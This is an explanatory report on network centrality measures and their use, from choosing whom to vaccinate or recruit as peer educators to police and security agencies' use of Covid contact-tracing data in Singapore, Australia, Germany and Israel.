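# Network centrality targeting, from public health to surveillance and repression

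## What makes a person central in a network?

Network centrality targeting means choosing people for an intervention by their position in a record of who has contact with whom. The record is a network, or graph, made up of people (nodes) and the recorded ties between them (edges). A tie can stand for a friendship, a phone call, a shared needle or a joint arrest. A centrality is any number that ranks a person by position in the network. Epidemiologists use centralities to decide whom to vaccinate, warn or recruit. Police forces, armies and intelligence agencies have used them, or similar methods, to decide whom to watch, arrest or kill.

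The idea that a person's position in a network matters separately from their personality predates the mathematics of centrality. In the fall of 1932, 14 girls ran away from the Hudson School for Girls in upstate New York within two weeks, about 30 times the normal rate. The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno and his collaborator Helen Jennings had mapped the girls' feelings toward one another, and Moreno argued that a girl's place on that map determined whether and when she ran away. Borgatti, Mehra and colleagues (2009), in *Network Analysis in the Social Sciences*, present this as the start of the field. Alex Bavelas introduced the term "centrality" in 1948 for communication in small groups. Bavelas's laboratory at MIT then had groups solve problems while passing messages only along permitted channels. Groups arranged in a star, with one person in the middle, outperformed groups in a circle, although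 the circle had the shortest possible solution time in theory. People at the edge of the star sent what they knew to the person in the middle, who worked out the answer and sent it back.

By 1979 there were many measures of centrality and little agreement about them. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, complained that for some of them "it is difficult or impossible to discover what, if anything, they are measuring". Freeman considered a star network, in which everyone is tied only to one person at the hub. That person has the most ties, lies between the most pairs of other people, and has the shortest total distance to everyone. Any of these properties could be what "central" means, so Freeman kept all three as separate measures, called degree, betweenness and closeness. Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, catalogues more than 400 measures, and the field still has no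 agreed definition of centrality.

### Four measures on one network

In a star the three classic measures agree. David Krackhardt, who studied power in organisations, published a fictional network of ten people and 18 ties in 1990 to show how the measures differ. It is shaped like a kite, with seven people in a dense cluster and three in a tail. The names below are the traditional ones, as in *krackhardt_kite_graph*, part of the manual for NetworkX, a software library for network analysis. The degrees, closeness and betweenness match the values in NetworkX's *Krackhardt Centrality*. The eigenvector scores are calculated from the same ties and scaled so that the top score is 1.

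| Person | Has ties to | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre | Beverley, Carol, Diane, Fernando | 4 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Beverley | Andre, Diane, Ed, Garth | 4 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Carol | Andre, Diane, Fernando | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Diane | Andre, Beverley, Carol, Ed, Fernando, Garth | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Ed | Beverley, Diane, Garth | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.59 |
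| Fernando | Andre, Carol, Diane, Garth, Heather | 5 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Garth | Beverley, Diane, Ed, Fernando, Heather | 5 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Heather | Fernando, Garth, Ike | 3 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Ike | Heather, Jane | 2 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Jane | Ike | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.02 |

**Degree** is the number of ties a person has. To compare networks of different sizes, analysts divide it by the largest number possible, which is everyone else in the network:

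degree centrality of v = k(v) / (N − 1)

Here k(v) is the number of v's ties and N is the number of people. Diane has six of nine possible ties, so she scores 0.67 and ranks first. Freeman interpreted degree as a measure of communication activity. Degree is also the easiest of the four measures to compute, since it requires only a person's list of contacts.

**Closeness** depends on distance, the number of steps on the shortest path between two people:

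closeness of v = (N − 1) / (sum of the distances from v to everyone else)

Fernando reaches five people in one step, three in two steps and Jane in three. These distances add up to 14, so his score is 9/14, or 0.64. Diane has more direct contacts but is further from the tail (Jane is four steps away), so her distances add up to 15 and her score is 0.60. Bavelas took closeness to mean that a message starting from the closest person would spread through the whole network in the least time. Harold Leavitt, who ran one of the first experiments at Bavelas's laboratory, stressed a second interpretation, that a person close to everybody is independent because they need few go-betweens. The formula breaks down if even one person is out of reach, because that distance is infinite, and many recorded networks are in several disconnected pieces.

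**Betweenness** counts how often a person lies on the shortest paths between other people:

betweenness of v = sum, over all pairs s and t, of g(s,t,v) / g(s,t)

In this formula, g(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and g(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through v. When a pair has several shortest paths, the people on them share the credit, as if each path were equally likely. Each of the ten people could stand between 36 pairs of the others, so dividing by 36 gives the figures in the table. Heather is on every shortest path from Ike or Jane to the seven people in the cluster, which makes 14 pairs, and 14/36 is 0.39. Diane gets full credit for only one pair, Carol and Ed, and shares the credit for six others.

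Freeman treated betweenness as a measure of potential control, because a go-between can withhold or distort messages. According to Luhtala, Kuikka and Kaski (2025) in *Network Centrality Metrics Based on Unrestricted Paths, Walks, and Cycles*, Krackhardt noted that such a person may also hear from sources that do not repeat one another. Borgatti and colleagues give the Medici as a historical example. A study of marriages and financial dealings in fifteenth-century Florence attributed the family's rise to its high betweenness among the city's powerful families.

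**Eigenvector centrality** is the odd one out, because its definition is circular. It comes from the sociologist Phillip Bonacich, who, according to Wan, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Centrality Metrics and Their Implications in Network Resilience*, measured a node's power by the power of its neighbours:

score of v = (1/λ) × (sum of the scores of everyone with a tie to v)

The constant λ, which mathematicians call the largest eigenvalue of the table of ties, is the same for everybody (about 4.3 in the kite). One can find the scores by giving everyone a 1, replacing each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores, rescaling the results, and repeating until the numbers settle. Diane comes first again. Carol and Heather have three ties each, but Carol scores 0.59 and Heather 0.41, because all of Carol's ties lead to well-connected people and one of Heather's leads to Ike.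 Heather has the highest betweenness in the network but ranks eighth out of ten on this measure.

### What flows, and what the user wants

Targeted removal means taking a chosen person out of a network, whether by vaccination, arrest or killing. If Diane, the best-connected member of the kite, were removed, the other nine could all still reach one another. Only Carol and Ed would be further apart, at three steps instead of two. Removing Heather, who has half as many ties, would cut Ike and Jane off from the other seven. But Diane would be the better choice for telling as many people as possible directly, and Fernando or Garth for getting news to everyone quickly.

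"Most central" has no meaning until someone specifies what moves along the ties. Closeness and betweenness count only shortest paths, which suits an addressed parcel but not a virus, which has no destination, or a rumour, which can return to people who have already heard it. Borgatti's *Centrality and network flow* (2005) sorted flows by the routes they can follow and by whether they move, like a parcel, or are copied, like gossip. In simulation, standard formulas gave wrong answers when the flow did not match their assumptions, and the most common measures did not fit most of the flows that researchers care about. Wan and colleagues similarly complain that researchers studying attacks on networks often choose degree or betweenness because they are popular, without justifying the choice.

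Luhtala and colleagues try to fix this with measures that count every route up to a set length, including routes that double back. Their version of betweenness gives more weight to alternative routes, but its results are similar to those of the standard version. Betweenness can also be useful in practice even though viruses don't spread only along shortest paths. *Modelling the Spread of COVID-19 on Malaysian Contact Networks* (Abdul Razak and Expert, 2021) simulated infections among 148 students and found that testing those with the highest betweenness contained the outbreak better than testing those with the highest degree or closeness.

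Who counts as central depends as much on the user's purpose as on what flows through the network. Borgatti's *The Key Player Problem*, which had funding from the US Office of Naval Research, separates two tasks: finding the people whose removal would most disrupt a network, and finding the people who together reach the most others. A health agency wants to know whom to immunise and whom to train as peer educators. An army wants to know whom to arrest and whom to watch, turn or feed false information. Borgatti ran one algorithm on both kinds of network. In an acquaintance network of 293 drug injectors in Hartford, Connecticut, it found two people whose immunisation or quarantine would split the main group nearly in half, and 14 who could carry HIV prevention advice to just over half of that group. In a network of 63 suspected terrorists, it found three people whose isolation would break the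 network into seven pieces, and three who could pass information to everyone else within two steps. Two people were in both sets of three. Because the program only deleted nodes from a diagram, the results show that it solves the problem as posed, but not how the people in either network would have reacted.

Borgatti also found that the most central individuals are often a poor group to choose, because their positions overlap. In the kite, removing either Fernando or Garth alone disconnects nobody, but removing both cuts Heather, Ike and Jane off from the remaining five, which separates 15 pairs of people. Heather has the highest betweenness and is the best single person to remove, but she is not in the best pair, because removing her with any one member of the cluster separates only 12 pairs.

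### Ranking, chaining, association and similarity

People use "network targeting" for at least four operations, only one of which involves a centrality measure. They need different data and go wrong in different ways, and the kite is small enough to work through all of them by hand. If Jane is the only person an investigator already suspects, she is the seed, the person from whom a search of the network starts.

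**Centrality ranking** does not use that suspicion. It scores everyone in the network, and Diane, Heather or Fernando ranks first depending on the measure. The ranking would be the same if the suspect were Ed. It does require a reasonably complete map of the network, since a missing tie can change the order.

**Contact chaining** means collecting everyone within a set number of steps, or hops, of a seed. One hop from Jane brings in Ike, and two hops add Heather. Three hops add Fernando and Garth, and four cover all ten people. Chaining produces an unranked list of names, which grows very fast on real data. If everyone had 100 contacts with no overlap, two hops would take in about 10,000 people and three hops about a million. Real contacts do overlap, so the true numbers are lower, but the number of permitted hops matters so much because each hop multiplies the size of the list.

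**Association scoring** rates people by the number or closeness of their ties to seeds. With Jane as the seed, Ike scores highest and Heather comes next. Diane, who has more ties than anyone, shares last place with four others. If the seeds were Carol and Ed instead, Diane would rank first, as the only person with a tie to both. The score depends heavily on who counts as a seed, and a wrongly chosen seed raises the score of everyone nearby.

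**Similarity scoring** rates people by how closely their behaviour resembles that of known cases, and it doesn't require any ties between them. If Jane changes phones every week and often travels between the same two towns, and Andre does the same, then Andre scores high even though he is four hops away and may never have heard of her. Similarity scoring is easy to confuse with the other three operations because an analyst who draws a line between any two people with similar travel habits gets a diagram that looks like a contact network, although the person in the middle is only the most typical traveller. Borgatti and colleagues list similarities as one of four kinds of link between people, along with social relations, interactions and flows, and note that social scientists usually keep these apart.

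Real programmes often combine these operations, for instance by chaining outward from a seed and then scoring the people found. The rest of this report uses the four categories to sort the health, police, military and intelligence cases, because many systems that officials or journalists describe as network targeting never compute centrality.

Whichever operation a programme uses, it will rank someone highest, even in a network that contains nobody worth finding. Judging the output requires three more numbers. The base rate is how common true cases are in the whole population searched. Recall is the share of true cases that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases. In a city of one million people with 100 true cases, the base rate is 1 in 10,000. A method that flags 90 of those cases and 1% of everyone else has a recall of 90%. But it also flags 9,999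 people who are not true cases, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. In a group of 1,000 people that contains all 100 cases, the base rate is 1 in 10. With the same error rates, the method would flag 90 true cases and only nine other people, so its precision would be about 91%.

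## How does public health use central people, and does it work?

Health researchers have proposed immunising well-connected people, watching them for early signs of an outbreak, and recruiting them to spread advice. The case for immunising them rests on mathematics and simulation, because researchers can't start epidemics to compare vaccination plans. One study of a real influenza outbreak supports watching them. Only recruitment has been tested in large randomised trials, and the results are mixed.

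### Why a few hubs can keep an epidemic going

An infection dies out if each infected person passes it on to fewer than one other person on average. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani applied this to a network in which people can catch the disease again after recovering. Their spreading rate, β, is the rate at which the infection crosses a tie divided by the rate at which people recover. If everyone has about the same number of ties, the infection persists only when β is above 1/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree.

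When degrees vary, the mean is no longer enough. An infection travels along ties, so it reaches a person with 100 ties about 100 times as often as a person with one. That person then has 100 ties along which to pass it on. Well-connected people therefore count twice, and the threshold depends on the mean of the squared degrees, ⟨k²⟩:

threshold value of β = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Two large towns can have the same average of ten contacts per person but different epidemic thresholds. Suppose everyone in the first town has exactly ten contacts, so the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1. In the second, 95% of people have five contacts and 5% are hubs with 105. The mean is still ten, but the mean square is 575, so the threshold is about 0.017. A disease with a spreading rate of 0.05 would die out in the first town and persist in the second.

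The same arithmetic explains the appeal of targeted removal. Immunising a random 5% of the second town raises its threshold only from 0.017 to 0.018. If ties form at random, immunising the hubs, who are also 5% of the town but hold more than half of the tie ends, raises it to about 0.34. Random immunisation would have to cover about 95% of the town to achieve the same effect.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared two simulated networks with an average of six ties per person. In the first, most people had a similar number of ties, and immunising about 38% of them stopped the infection whether they were chosen at random or by number of ties. The second was scale-free, meaning that a few people have far more ties than most and the mean squared number of ties, ⟨k²⟩, keeps growing with the network. There, immunising the best-connected 16% was enough, while random immunisation had to cover almost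 everyone. In an infinitely large scale-free network, the epidemic threshold, which is the transmission rate below which an infection dies out, is zero. Real populations are finite and do have a threshold, although it shrinks slowly as the network grows.

The advantage of targeting depends on how much the number of contacts varies from person to person. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought that the number of sexual partners varied enough for prevention campaigns to concentrate on the people with the most.

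### Bridges between communities

A ranking by degree can miss people like Heather in the kite network, who has only three ties but is the only link between the cluster and the tail. Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, simulated epidemics in networks of dense communities with few ties between them. An outbreak in such a network may die out in one community before it reaches the next, or it may spread through them one after another and last a long time. The people who carry it between communities need not have many contacts. As Salathé and Jones made the communities more separate, degree and betweenness became less correlated.

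When vaccine was scarce, immunising the people with the highest betweenness left fewer people infected than immunising those with the highest degree. A related measure, which counts random routes through a person as well as the shortest ones, worked even better. It also beat degree on friendship data from five American universities, especially at low coverage, which is realistic for a new disease because there is usually little vaccine at first.

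Both measures need a map of the whole network. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) ranks betweenness among the most effective ways to choose whom to immunise, but adds that it is hardly feasible in practice because of the information it requires.

### The friendship paradox

Public health workers can reach hubs without a map of the network because, on average, your friends have more friends than you do. The sociologist Scott Feld published this result in 1991, and others later named it the friendship paradox.

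The proof takes a few lines. Suppose everyone writes down the names of all their contacts. A person with k contacts appears on k lists, so the total number of entries is the sum of k over everybody. Now write each named person's own degree next to the name. Someone with k contacts contributes the number k on k different lists, so these figures add up to the sum of k². The average degree of a listed contact is therefore

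⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩ = ⟨k⟩ + (variance of degree) / ⟨k⟩

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if everyone has the same number of contacts. Otherwise, the average contact has more ties than the average person. The left-hand side of the equation is also the reciprocal of the epidemic threshold. Asking people to name their contacts follows ties, as a virus does, so both reach hubs more often than random selection would.

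In the second town, the average person has ten contacts and the average listed contact has 57.5. In the kite, the averages are 3.6 and 4.2. The paradox doesn't hold for everyone. Diane, for example, has six ties, while her contacts average four.

In their review *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, Lee and Jo (2026) distinguish this average from a slightly different one. A field worker would normally pick a random person and then a random contact of that person, which gives short contact lists the same weight as long ones. The resulting average depends on who is tied to whom as well as on the degrees. Mathematicians have proved that it also never falls below the mean, and in the kite it is 3.9.

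Which friend people name also matters. Lee and Jo describe a study of about 90,000 mobile phone users in which people had more contacts, on average, than the person they called most. The friendship paradox held across the whole network because of more distant acquaintances. A survey that asks only for a best friend may therefore lose much of the benefit.

### Immunising acquaintances

In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham based a vaccination plan on the paradox. Health workers pick people at random, ask each of them to name one contact, and vaccinate the contact. They don't need to count ties or map the network. In the second town, only 5% of people are hubs, but just over half of the people named would be hubs. For scale-free networks, Cohen and colleagues calculated that this method reduces the share of people who must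 be immunised from nearly everyone to about 25%.

Chen and Lu (2017), in *An Immunization Strategy for Hidden Populations*, simulated this plan alongside others in a hub-heavy network of 10,000 people. They were interested in groups such as drug injectors and sex workers, who often avoid health services because of stigma or fear of the law. No list of these people exists, so a random sample cannot be drawn. Their own proposal builds on respondent-driven sampling, in which participants give coupons to people they know, who can then come forward. Health workers would immunise participants who report more than a certain number of contacts.

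| Whom to immunise | What the planner must know | Share needed to end the infection |
|---|---|---|
| Random people | Nothing about ties | 90% |
| A random contact of a random person | One name from each person asked | 31% |
| Well-connected people who come forward with coupons | How many contacts each participant has | 8% |
| The best-connected people | How many contacts everyone has | 7% |

The 8% figure applies when the chain of coupons can run as long as necessary. With a more realistic sample of 1,000 participants, the coupon method did about as well as acquaintance immunisation in a real network of men who have sex with men, and better in three online social networks.

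In simulations with more ordinary contact patterns, vaccinating named acquaintances also works better than vaccinating random people, though the advantage varies. Lee and Jo report a simulation of ten vaccinations a day, based on a French survey of 2,029 people's close-range contacts. In a version where people's contacts rarely knew one another, the epidemic peaked at 437 infections without vaccination, 174 with random vaccination, 62 with vaccination of named contacts and 16 with vaccination of the best-connected people. In a simulation on the mapped networks of 75 Indian villages, random vaccination reduced infections by 32.3%, and naming contacts added only another 10.7%. Choosing people by degree or betweenness from the full map cut infections by about two-thirds compared with random vaccination. Naming contacts therefore provides part of the benefit of a full map, and it can work better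 than a map that is missing more than half of the people.

Acquaintance immunisation is better at reaching hubs than bridges. In the kite, it would select Diane 16% of the time and Heather 9%, whereas a lottery would select each 10% of the time. Salathé and Jones designed a variant for finding bridges. It follows a chain of randomly chosen contacts until it reaches someone who knows no more than one of the people already on the chain, which suggests that the chain has crossed into a different community. In their simulations, the variant usually did at least as well as acquaintance immunisation. It did worse in a population with almost completely separate communities, where outbreaks rarely crossed over and protecting the bridges achieved nothing.

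Contact tracers are even more likely to reach hubs if they work backwards. They usually look for people a patient may have infected, but in backward tracing they look for the person who infected the patient. That person is likely to have many contacts, having both caught the disease and passed it on. In a simulation that Lee and Jo describe, which used real contacts among 567 people in Copenhagen, backward tracing cut the peak of the epidemic by about half.

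### An influenza outbreak at Harvard

The best-known test on a real disease examined whether central people could give early warning of an outbreak. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, followed influenza among Harvard undergraduates from September to December 2009, during the H1N1 pandemic. They enrolled 319 randomly chosen students and 425 students whom that group had named as friends. If friends are more central, they should fall ill sooner.

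Based on diagnoses at the university health service, the epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6). Using only the data available up to each day, the researchers could have detected the gap on day 16, 46 days before diagnoses peaked. Students' ratings of their own popularity did not provide this early warning. Other people's nominations apparently contain information about a person's position that the person cannot easily supply.

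The evidence that the friends caught flu earlier is stronger than the evidence for how much earlier. Medical staff diagnosed influenza in only 8% of the sample, or about 60 students. The friends were ahead by just 3.2 days when flu was measured by self-reported symptoms, which 32% of the sample had. Self-reports include milder cases, because students with mild symptoms often don't see a doctor. The twice-weekly e-mail surveys also began only on October 23, close to the national peak. The study covered only one outbreak at one college, and Christakis and Fowler expected the lead to vary with the disease and the network.

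Lee and Jo cite similar patterns in the spread of Twitter hashtags, where a group of followed accounts used popular tags 7.1 days before a random group did. Because hashtags are not infections, the study provides little evidence of how much notice a health agency would get.

### Spreading health advice through friends

Unlike a virus, advice may not spread through a single contact, because people may need to see several neighbours adopt a practice before they try it. Researchers can also hand out advice at random, so proper trials are possible.

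*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a trial with 24,702 participants in 176 isolated villages in western Honduras. Community health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to give advice on topics such as prenatal care, breastfeeding and treating diarrhoea. The researchers randomly assigned each village one of eight shares of households to visit, ranging from none to all. They also randomised the selection method, either choosing households at random or choosing a random social contact of each randomly picked household. At the end, they measured 117 items of knowledge, attitude and practice among all participants, including those whose households had received no visits.

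Picking friends was discernibly more efficient for 34 of the 117 outcomes, and for those it reduced the share of households that needed visits by an average of 7.4%. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only households that had received at least 15 visits, picking friends did better on 93 outcomes, but the average reduction shrank to 2.9%. The advantage was greatest in villages where health workers visited only a small share of households. Knowledge spread more easily than practices. For 10 of the 44 practices, the effect reached people at least two social ties away from a visited household.

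Airoldi and Christakis conclude that advising a well-chosen fraction of a village could have the same effect as advising everyone. But much of that reduction in visits is also possible with randomly chosen households. For the belief that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child, visiting 32% of households matched the result of visiting all of them, whether the households were nominated as friends or picked at random. For the belief that fathers should come along to prenatal care, the figures were 32% with friends and 39% with random households. The researchers also found a direct effect on the visited households for only 33 of the 117 outcomes, so for the other 84 there was little effect for a partly visited village to match.

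Lee and Jo summarise two other field trials that found larger gains. In Mumbai, researchers promoted iron-fortified salt to 20% of the women in each of 50 residential buildings. Where they chose random friends of random women, or pairs of friends, 21–22% of women bought the salt, compared with 13% where they chose random women and 7% where they approached nobody. In 521 villages in the Indian state of Haryana, researchers gave information about childhood immunisation either to the heads of random households or to people whom villagers nominated as good at spreading news. The nominees' villages vaccinated 21% more children. Because the researchers asked villagers directly for good communicators, this trial is evidence for using local knowledge more than for the friendship paradox.

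Other studies have found little or no benefit from some ways of choosing central people. *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) reviews the earlier literature, including a trial in Honduras where nomination produced either no improvement or a marginal one, depending on the outcome. In 2018 Chin, Eckles and Ugander compared selection methods using improved statistics and concluded that nomination did not measurably help. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi showed that, under some theoretical assumptions, recruiting a few more people at random is better than carefully mapping the network. Lee and Jo simulated an anti-drinking programme based on 4,819 American high school students. The programme did no better when random participants brought their friends along, but it did do better when it targeted the students with the most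 friendship nominations or the highest betweenness.

Asking for a friend's name takes only one extra question, so even a small improvement can justify it. But the trials don't show that a handful of central people can reliably change a community's habits.

### Choosing peer leaders for HIV prevention

Prevention programmes often train members of a high-risk group to promote condoms and HIV testing among their acquaintances. They have usually recruited the most popular people. Some of these programmes worked, but at least one large trial failed, which led some researchers to suspect that popularity was the wrong criterion.

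Wilder and colleagues tested an alternative with 713 homeless young people at drop-in centres in a large American city. Their program, CHANGE, works from a partial map of the network. Social workers ask a random sample of young people whom they regularly spend time with, then ask one random contact of each the same question. This uses the friendship paradox to find people who can describe more of the network. CHANGE then looks for the group of leaders who would together reach the most people. Because no one knows how readily advice spreads between young people, it picks a group that should do reasonably well however readily it spreads. It also assumes that only half of those invited will turn up, and plans each new round of invitations around those who did.

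The trial compared these leaders with leaders chosen for having the most ties, and with a group that received no programme. Key risk behaviours for HIV fell by a statistically significant amount only where CHANGE had picked the leaders. This counts against the simplest form of centrality targeting, which chooses people by their number of ties, or degree. It also fits Borgatti's finding that the most central individuals often make a poor team because their positions overlap.

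In an earlier pilot, *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*, Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016) recruited 62 homeless young people and used an algorithm to select 11 leaders. The share who had taken an HIV test in the past six months rose from 57.9% to 82.4% after one month and was 76.3% after three. Condom use barely changed, from 63.9% to 65.8%. The abstract reports no comparison group, and only 38 participants remained at three months, so the pilot can't show that the leaders caused the rise in testing.

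Mapping the network was the laborious part, as social workers often needed a week or more to interview young people about their contacts. Wilder and colleagues had tried using Facebook instead in pilot studies, but some of the young people did not use it, and many who did were not Facebook friends with the people they spent time with.

### Consent, benefit and names

Health researchers consider this kind of targeting acceptable under certain conditions, the most formal of which is consent. The Harvard students and the participants in Honduras gave informed consent, and Yale's ethics board and the Honduran health ministry approved the data collection in Honduras. *Social network structure and depression by gender in rural Honduras*, which uses data from the same villages, describes the adults' consent as verbal. People could decline to participate, and about 19% of the villagers in the census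 did not take part in the trial. Friend nomination complicates consent somewhat, because researchers get a person's name from someone else before asking that person, who can still refuse the vaccine or the visit.

The person chosen also benefits from the vaccine, advice or training, so a mistaken choice does little harm. A vaccine given to the wrong person still protects that person. *Predicting and containing epidemic risk using on-line friendship networks* (Coviello, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2019) illustrates that a method can be useful despite many mistakes. The study used data from the review site Yelp and treated two users as having met if they reviewed the same business on the same day. Of 72,786 users with at least one online friend and one such encounter, only 9,527 had a friend among the people they had "met", so the friendship list was a very poor guide to who had met whom.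 Yet in simulations, immunising random friends of random users contained outbreaks just as well as immunising people chosen from the encounter records, with a small number of extra doses.

Finally, health workers using this method have little need to keep names, because they can forget who named whom once the vaccination is done. Cohen and colleagues also suggested skipping a few named contacts and vaccinating a few random people directly, so that nobody could be sure a vaccinated person had been named. The plan would lose little of its efficiency.

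To test the method, researchers needed far more data than a health agency would need to use it. In the Honduras trial, the team collected photographs and GPS coordinates of everyone who enrolled and planned to record the social ties within each village, according to the trial's protocol, *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017). At Harvard, 744 students enrolled, but the researchers had information on 1,789 because participants had named the rest as friends or as friends of friends.

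An agency that already has a full record of contacts has less reason to be so sparing. Lee and Jo describe a simulation using a week of smart-card data from three million bus passengers in Singapore. Watching the 0.01% of passengers with the most contacts gave earlier and steadier warning of an epidemic than watching random contacts of random passengers. In a preprint of the influenza study, Christakis and Fowler suggested that search engines could follow the online behaviour of central people, and might identify them by reconstructing social networks from e-mail records. The aim was still to detect epidemics, but this version doesn't require asking people or discarding their names.

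The mathematics does not require that the people targeted consent or benefit, or that their names be forgotten afterwards. Cohen and colleagues ended their vaccination paper by applying the result to "terrorist networks", which they thought could be broken up efficiently by removing people named by other members. A person named this way has not consented and does not benefit, and whoever removes them has to keep their name.

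## When has health contact data reached the police?

Using a vaccination plan against terrorist networks is an example of repurposing, which means using data or a method for something other than its original purpose. This example involves only a method. Anyone can use a formula from epidemiology without seeing a patient's record, and no legislature can withdraw a formula once it is published. Contact data is easier to control, because an agency can delete it and a law can keep it from the police. But it also names particular people, who often provided it for a different reason.

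During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments collected contact records on a huge scale, often after promising to use them only against the virus. Police in Singapore, Australia and Germany asked for some of these records anyway. In the cases that became public, they wanted to know who had been near a crime, and nothing suggests that they ranked anyone by centrality.

### Singapore's promise

Singapore's TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to record which other users had been close by. Each phone kept an encrypted list for 25 days, and the health ministry collected it only if the owner tested positive. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). At the time, the app had just begun to register users' national identity numbers as well as their phone numbers.

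Seven months later, the government disclosed that the promise had been wrong. Desmond Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, told Parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) allowed police to obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether's. The next day, Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, explained that police could order people to hand over their phone or the wearable token that some used instead. He said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

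According to Tan's speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), police had asked for the data only once, while investigating a murder in May 2020. The suspect's phone did not have the app, so the police learned nothing useful.

In February 2021, Singapore's Parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to investigating seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, killings, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. This gave police less access than they had under the code, but more than the public had been promised. The restriction overrides other laws, and officials who misuse the data face up to two years in prison, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021).

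Balakrishnan defended the exception, arguing that no class of data should be out of reach when lives are at stake, and pointed out that police could already obtain bank and phone records. Tan gave the example of a terrorist attack, after which contact data might reveal the rest of the group before it struck again. This would be contact chaining, with the attacker as the seed. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) replied that the government could have avoided the furore by making clear from the start that police would use their powers.

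It is hard to tell whether the disclosure discouraged people from taking part. Participation was 78% on January 5 and above 80% by February 1, but the later figure counts everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, including anyone who then deleted the app in protest.

Singapore's government eventually deleted the data, with one exception. According to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, police will keep the TraceTogether data from the May 2020 murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. The deletion also made the programme harder to evaluate. When a member of parliament asked how many cases the programme had found that ordinary tracing would have missed, the Ministry of Health answered in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026)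 that it no longer had the detailed records. The ministry put the programme's cost at about $180 million.

### Check-in records in Australia and Germany

Western Australia's SafeWA app recorded when people entered shops, pubs and other venues. The state premier promised on Facebook that only contact tracers would see the data, but the privacy policy users had to accept mentioned possible disclosure to law enforcement. The app started in November 2020, and police had applied for data by December 14.

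By the end of May 2021, Western Australian police had obtained six orders from justices of the peace for SafeWA data and made one further request, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*. The investigations ranged from a murder to an assault that cut someone's lip. The health department handed over data three times, and revealed this only when the state's auditor asked about access.

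After a biker gang leader was shot dead at a Perth speedway, police obtained the names, phone numbers and arrival times of 2,439 people who had attended the races, according to *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, an Associated Press investigation by Burke, Federman and colleagues (2022). Police eventually solved the murder with footprints, phone tracking and a confession.

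In June 2021 the state parliament banned such uses. Under the Parliament of Western Australia's *Protection of Information* act (2021), anyone who uses check-in data for a purpose unrelated to contact tracing can go to prison for three years, and courts can't admit the data as evidence except in cases about the check-in rules. Whoever holds the records must normally destroy them after 28 days. The ban applied retroactively to data from December 5, 2020 onward, except data that police had already obtained under an order.

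The act also covered only check-in records. Police acknowledged using data from the state's border-crossing passes 22 times in serious investigations, according to the Office of the Auditor General Western Australia's *COVID-19 Contact Tracing System* (2022). The auditor was also worried about the health department's main tracing database, which held records on 128,600 infected people and 41,400 of their contacts, with no date for deletion. The department did not log who viewed these records, so it could not tell whether anyone had done so improperly.

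The Australian states of Queensland and Victoria tightened their rules after police there had also sought check-in data. In the Australian Capital Territory, nobody had tried to obtain such data by August 2021, according to the ACT Parliamentary Counsel (2021), but the human rights commissioner still recommended removing the courts' power to order its disclosure.

In May 2020, the federal parliament had already made it a crime to use data from the national COVIDSafe app for almost anything except contact tracing. Intelligence agencies still picked up some of the data "incidentally" while collecting other material, but their inspector-general found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. The app found only two infected people whom tracers would otherwise have missed.

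Officials don't always obey a clear ban. In November 2021, a man was found with severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz. German law already restricted pandemic contact details to contact tracing, but investigators asked the local health office for the details of guests who had checked in with Luca, a private app that many venues used to register visitors. The office obtained data on 21 people from the app's operator and gave it to the police, who then questioned them. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) cites reports that the office had simulated an infection at the restaurant at the request of the police.

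The authorities involved admitted that this was unlawful. The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings and said that the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or ignored it (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022).

### A security service as contact tracer

In Israel, surveillance moved in the opposite direction, from the security service to the health ministry. In March 2020 the government ordered the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, to help trace infections using technology it already had for tracking militants' phones. The agency reconstructed each patient's movements over 14 days and identified everyone who had been close by for more than 15 minutes. This was one-hop contact chaining, with the patient as the seed. Neither the patients nor their contacts had a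 choice.

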